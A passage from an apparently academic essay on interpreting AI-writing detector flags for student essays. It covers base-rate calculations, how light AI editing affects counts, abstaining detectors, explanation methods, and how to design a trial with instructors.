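Multiplying out and collecting the terms with b on one side gives the odds that an essay is AI-written before the test:

$$\frac{b}{1-b} = \frac{pf}{(1-p)s}$$

The minimum base rate is therefore

$$b = \frac{pf}{pf + (1-p)s}$$

If half of the essays are human-written (p = 0.5), about 1% of the detector's flags are wrong (0.005 / 0.48). If 95% are human-written (p = 0.95), about 17% are wrong (0.0095 / 0.057). The same calculation can be done with counts. If 100 of 600 essays are AI-written, the detector flags 95 of them and 5 of the 500 human-written ones, so 5 of its 100 flags are wrong.

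A report could then state that a flag is at least 95% likely to be right only if at least 1 in 6 essays in the course is AI-written. An instructor who can't decide whether the share is 20% or 40% doesn't need to, because both are above that minimum. The minimum depends heavily on the false-positive rate, though. For a group of writers whose rate is 5% instead of 1%, at least half of their essays would have to be AI-written.

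### What the counts include

The counts also depend on how a report treats light AI editing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of abstracts that AI had lightly edited. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 students use no AI, 200 have it lightly edit their essays, and 100 submit AI-written ones. Even at the 38% rate, the example detector would flag 7 essays written without AI, 76 lightly edited ones and 95 AI-written ones.

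Of these 178 flags, 96% are right if light AI editing counts as AI writing, but only 53% are right if the course allows such editing. A report could avoid this ambiguity by giving all three counts: "Of 178 flagged essays, 95 are AI-written, 76 are human-written with light AI editing, and 7 involve no AI." It should also specify that it counts whole essays, not sentences.

The same study found that fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts remained flagged after a program reworded them to evade detection. If every student who submits an AI-written essay uses such a program, the detector flags at most 4 of those 100 essays, but it still flags 76 of the lightly edited ones.

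### Labels, abstentions and explanations

A verbal label lets readers avoid the numbers. Unlike OpenAI's "likely", a label that describes only the strength of the evidence would be accurate at any base rate. The top band in the table could be labeled "strong evidence of AI writing" and the third "no evidence either way". The instructor would still have to combine the label with a base rate, a step people often get wrong.

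A detector can also withhold a verdict in uncertain cases. In *Unmasking Social Bots*, Giroux, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2024) built a bot detector that estimates the uncertainty of each probability it produces and gives no verdict when the probability is too close to 50% given that uncertainty. In a test using Botometer's features and equal numbers of bots and humans, it gave no verdict on 10% of the humans and 12% of the bots. Accuracy rose from 93.9% to 97.2% on the accounts it did classify.

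The gain from abstention matters more where bots are rarer. Among 1,000 accounts, 150 of them bots, these error rates imply that about 73% of the original detector's flags would be right, compared with about 89% with abstention. However, 106 accounts would get no verdict. Giroux and colleagues didn't test how people respond to a missing verdict, and some people may find it suspicious in itself.

Creo and Ranganath's detector, TELL, explains its verdicts by marking passages as typical of AI or human writing and giving a reason for each. In a blind comparison, five language models chose its comments over those of human experts 72.3% of the time. Creo and Ranganath used models as judges because they could not afford human ones. They also warn that explanations can anchor readers to a wrong verdict.

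NOTAI.AI lists the features of a text, such as word length or repetition, that point most strongly to a human or an AI author. It wrongly flagged 71 of 1,340 human texts (5.3%). One language model rated 94.5% of its written explanations as faithful, and another rated 98.6% as faithful. A faithful explanation matches the detector's evidence, whether or not the verdict is right. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the explanations improve people's judgment.

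The few tests with people are not very encouraging. Koike, Kaneko and colleagues (2025), in *ExaGPT*, showed four people with a background in language technology a detector's verdicts, half of them wrong, with evidence for each, and asked whether each verdict was right. With ExaGPT, which displays similar phrases from texts of known origin, the participants answered correctly 61.5% of the time, compared with 47.9% to 57.3% for three other kinds of evidence. That is only 59 of 96 judgments, and guessing would get about 48 right.

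People may also prefer explanations that don't help them. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) compared three methods of showing which words influenced a detector. Participants predicted the detector's decisions least accurately with the method they rated most useful. Checking the cues also takes skill. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), experts identified AI-written articles very accurately, while non-experts did little better than chance.

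In research on AI-assisted fact-checking, *Show me the evidence* (2026) warns that written explanations can make people rely too much on an AI system. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants overwhelmingly found the underlying documents more useful than explanations, whether the system was right or wrong. For an essay, the nearest equivalent to those documents would be drafts and notes. A detector doesn't have these, but it could make better use of the space on the screen by reminding the instructor to request them.

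A detector's explanation for a flag can't replace counts, because the explanation can be accurate even when the flag is wrong. A person can write an essay with a formulaic opening, so an instructor who sees an essay flagged for one also needs to know how many human-written essays the detector flags for that reason.

### A trial with instructors

A trial could randomly assign each instructor to one of the four messages. Schulz and colleagues had every student work with both of their formats, but separate groups would be safer here because people carry what they learn from one format into the next. In the study by Brose and colleagues, people given the finished count answered 57% of first problems and 72% of all problems correctly.

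Each instructor would read real essays of known origin with a real detector's results, some flagged and some not. The essay should be on the screen, since its style may distract people from the counts. Instructors would judge essays from three imaginary courses with base rates of 1%, 5% and 50%. With the example detector, 49%, 83% and 99% of the flags would be right. These answers are far enough apart to show whether people use the base rate, unlike most answers in the experiment with radiologists. All the groups should learn the base rate from a description of the course. Otherwise the trial would only show that people do better with more information.

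To measure belief, the researchers could ask for the chance that a flagged essay is AI-written, and how many of 100 such flags are right and how many are wrong. Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015), in *Improving Public Interpretation of Probabilistic Test Results*, found that women who misjudged the chance for a single fetus could still divide a group of cases correctly.

Pighin and colleagues repeated a 2009 study in which natural frequencies had seemed to help elderly and less numerate people. That study had accepted any answer below 5%, so people who repeated the base rate were marked correct. Under that rule, about 60% of the new participants given natural frequencies counted as correct, but only 2% gave the exact answer. A trial should therefore report both the share of exact answers and how far answers were from the right one on average.

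Researchers should measure accusations separately from how well instructors understand a flag, because an instructor can misread a flag and still act fairly. *Same Rules, Mixed Messages* (2026) used scenarios to study how computing instructors, teaching assistants and students respond to suspected cheating. In a test of formats, instructors could choose between doing nothing, asking for drafts, talking to the student and filing a report. A good format should reduce reports in the course where half of the flags are wrong, without making instructors ignore flags in the course where 99% are right.

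A study would need about 360 people per group, or more than 1,400 in all, to detect a drop from 40% to 30% in the share of instructors who file a report. That is far more than the 28 radiologists or the 46 people who diagnosed imaginary patients.

To test retention, the researchers could show the same instructors a new flag five weeks later with only "98% AI" beside it. Instructors who had retained the lesson would ask what the number measures and how common AI-written essays are in the course.
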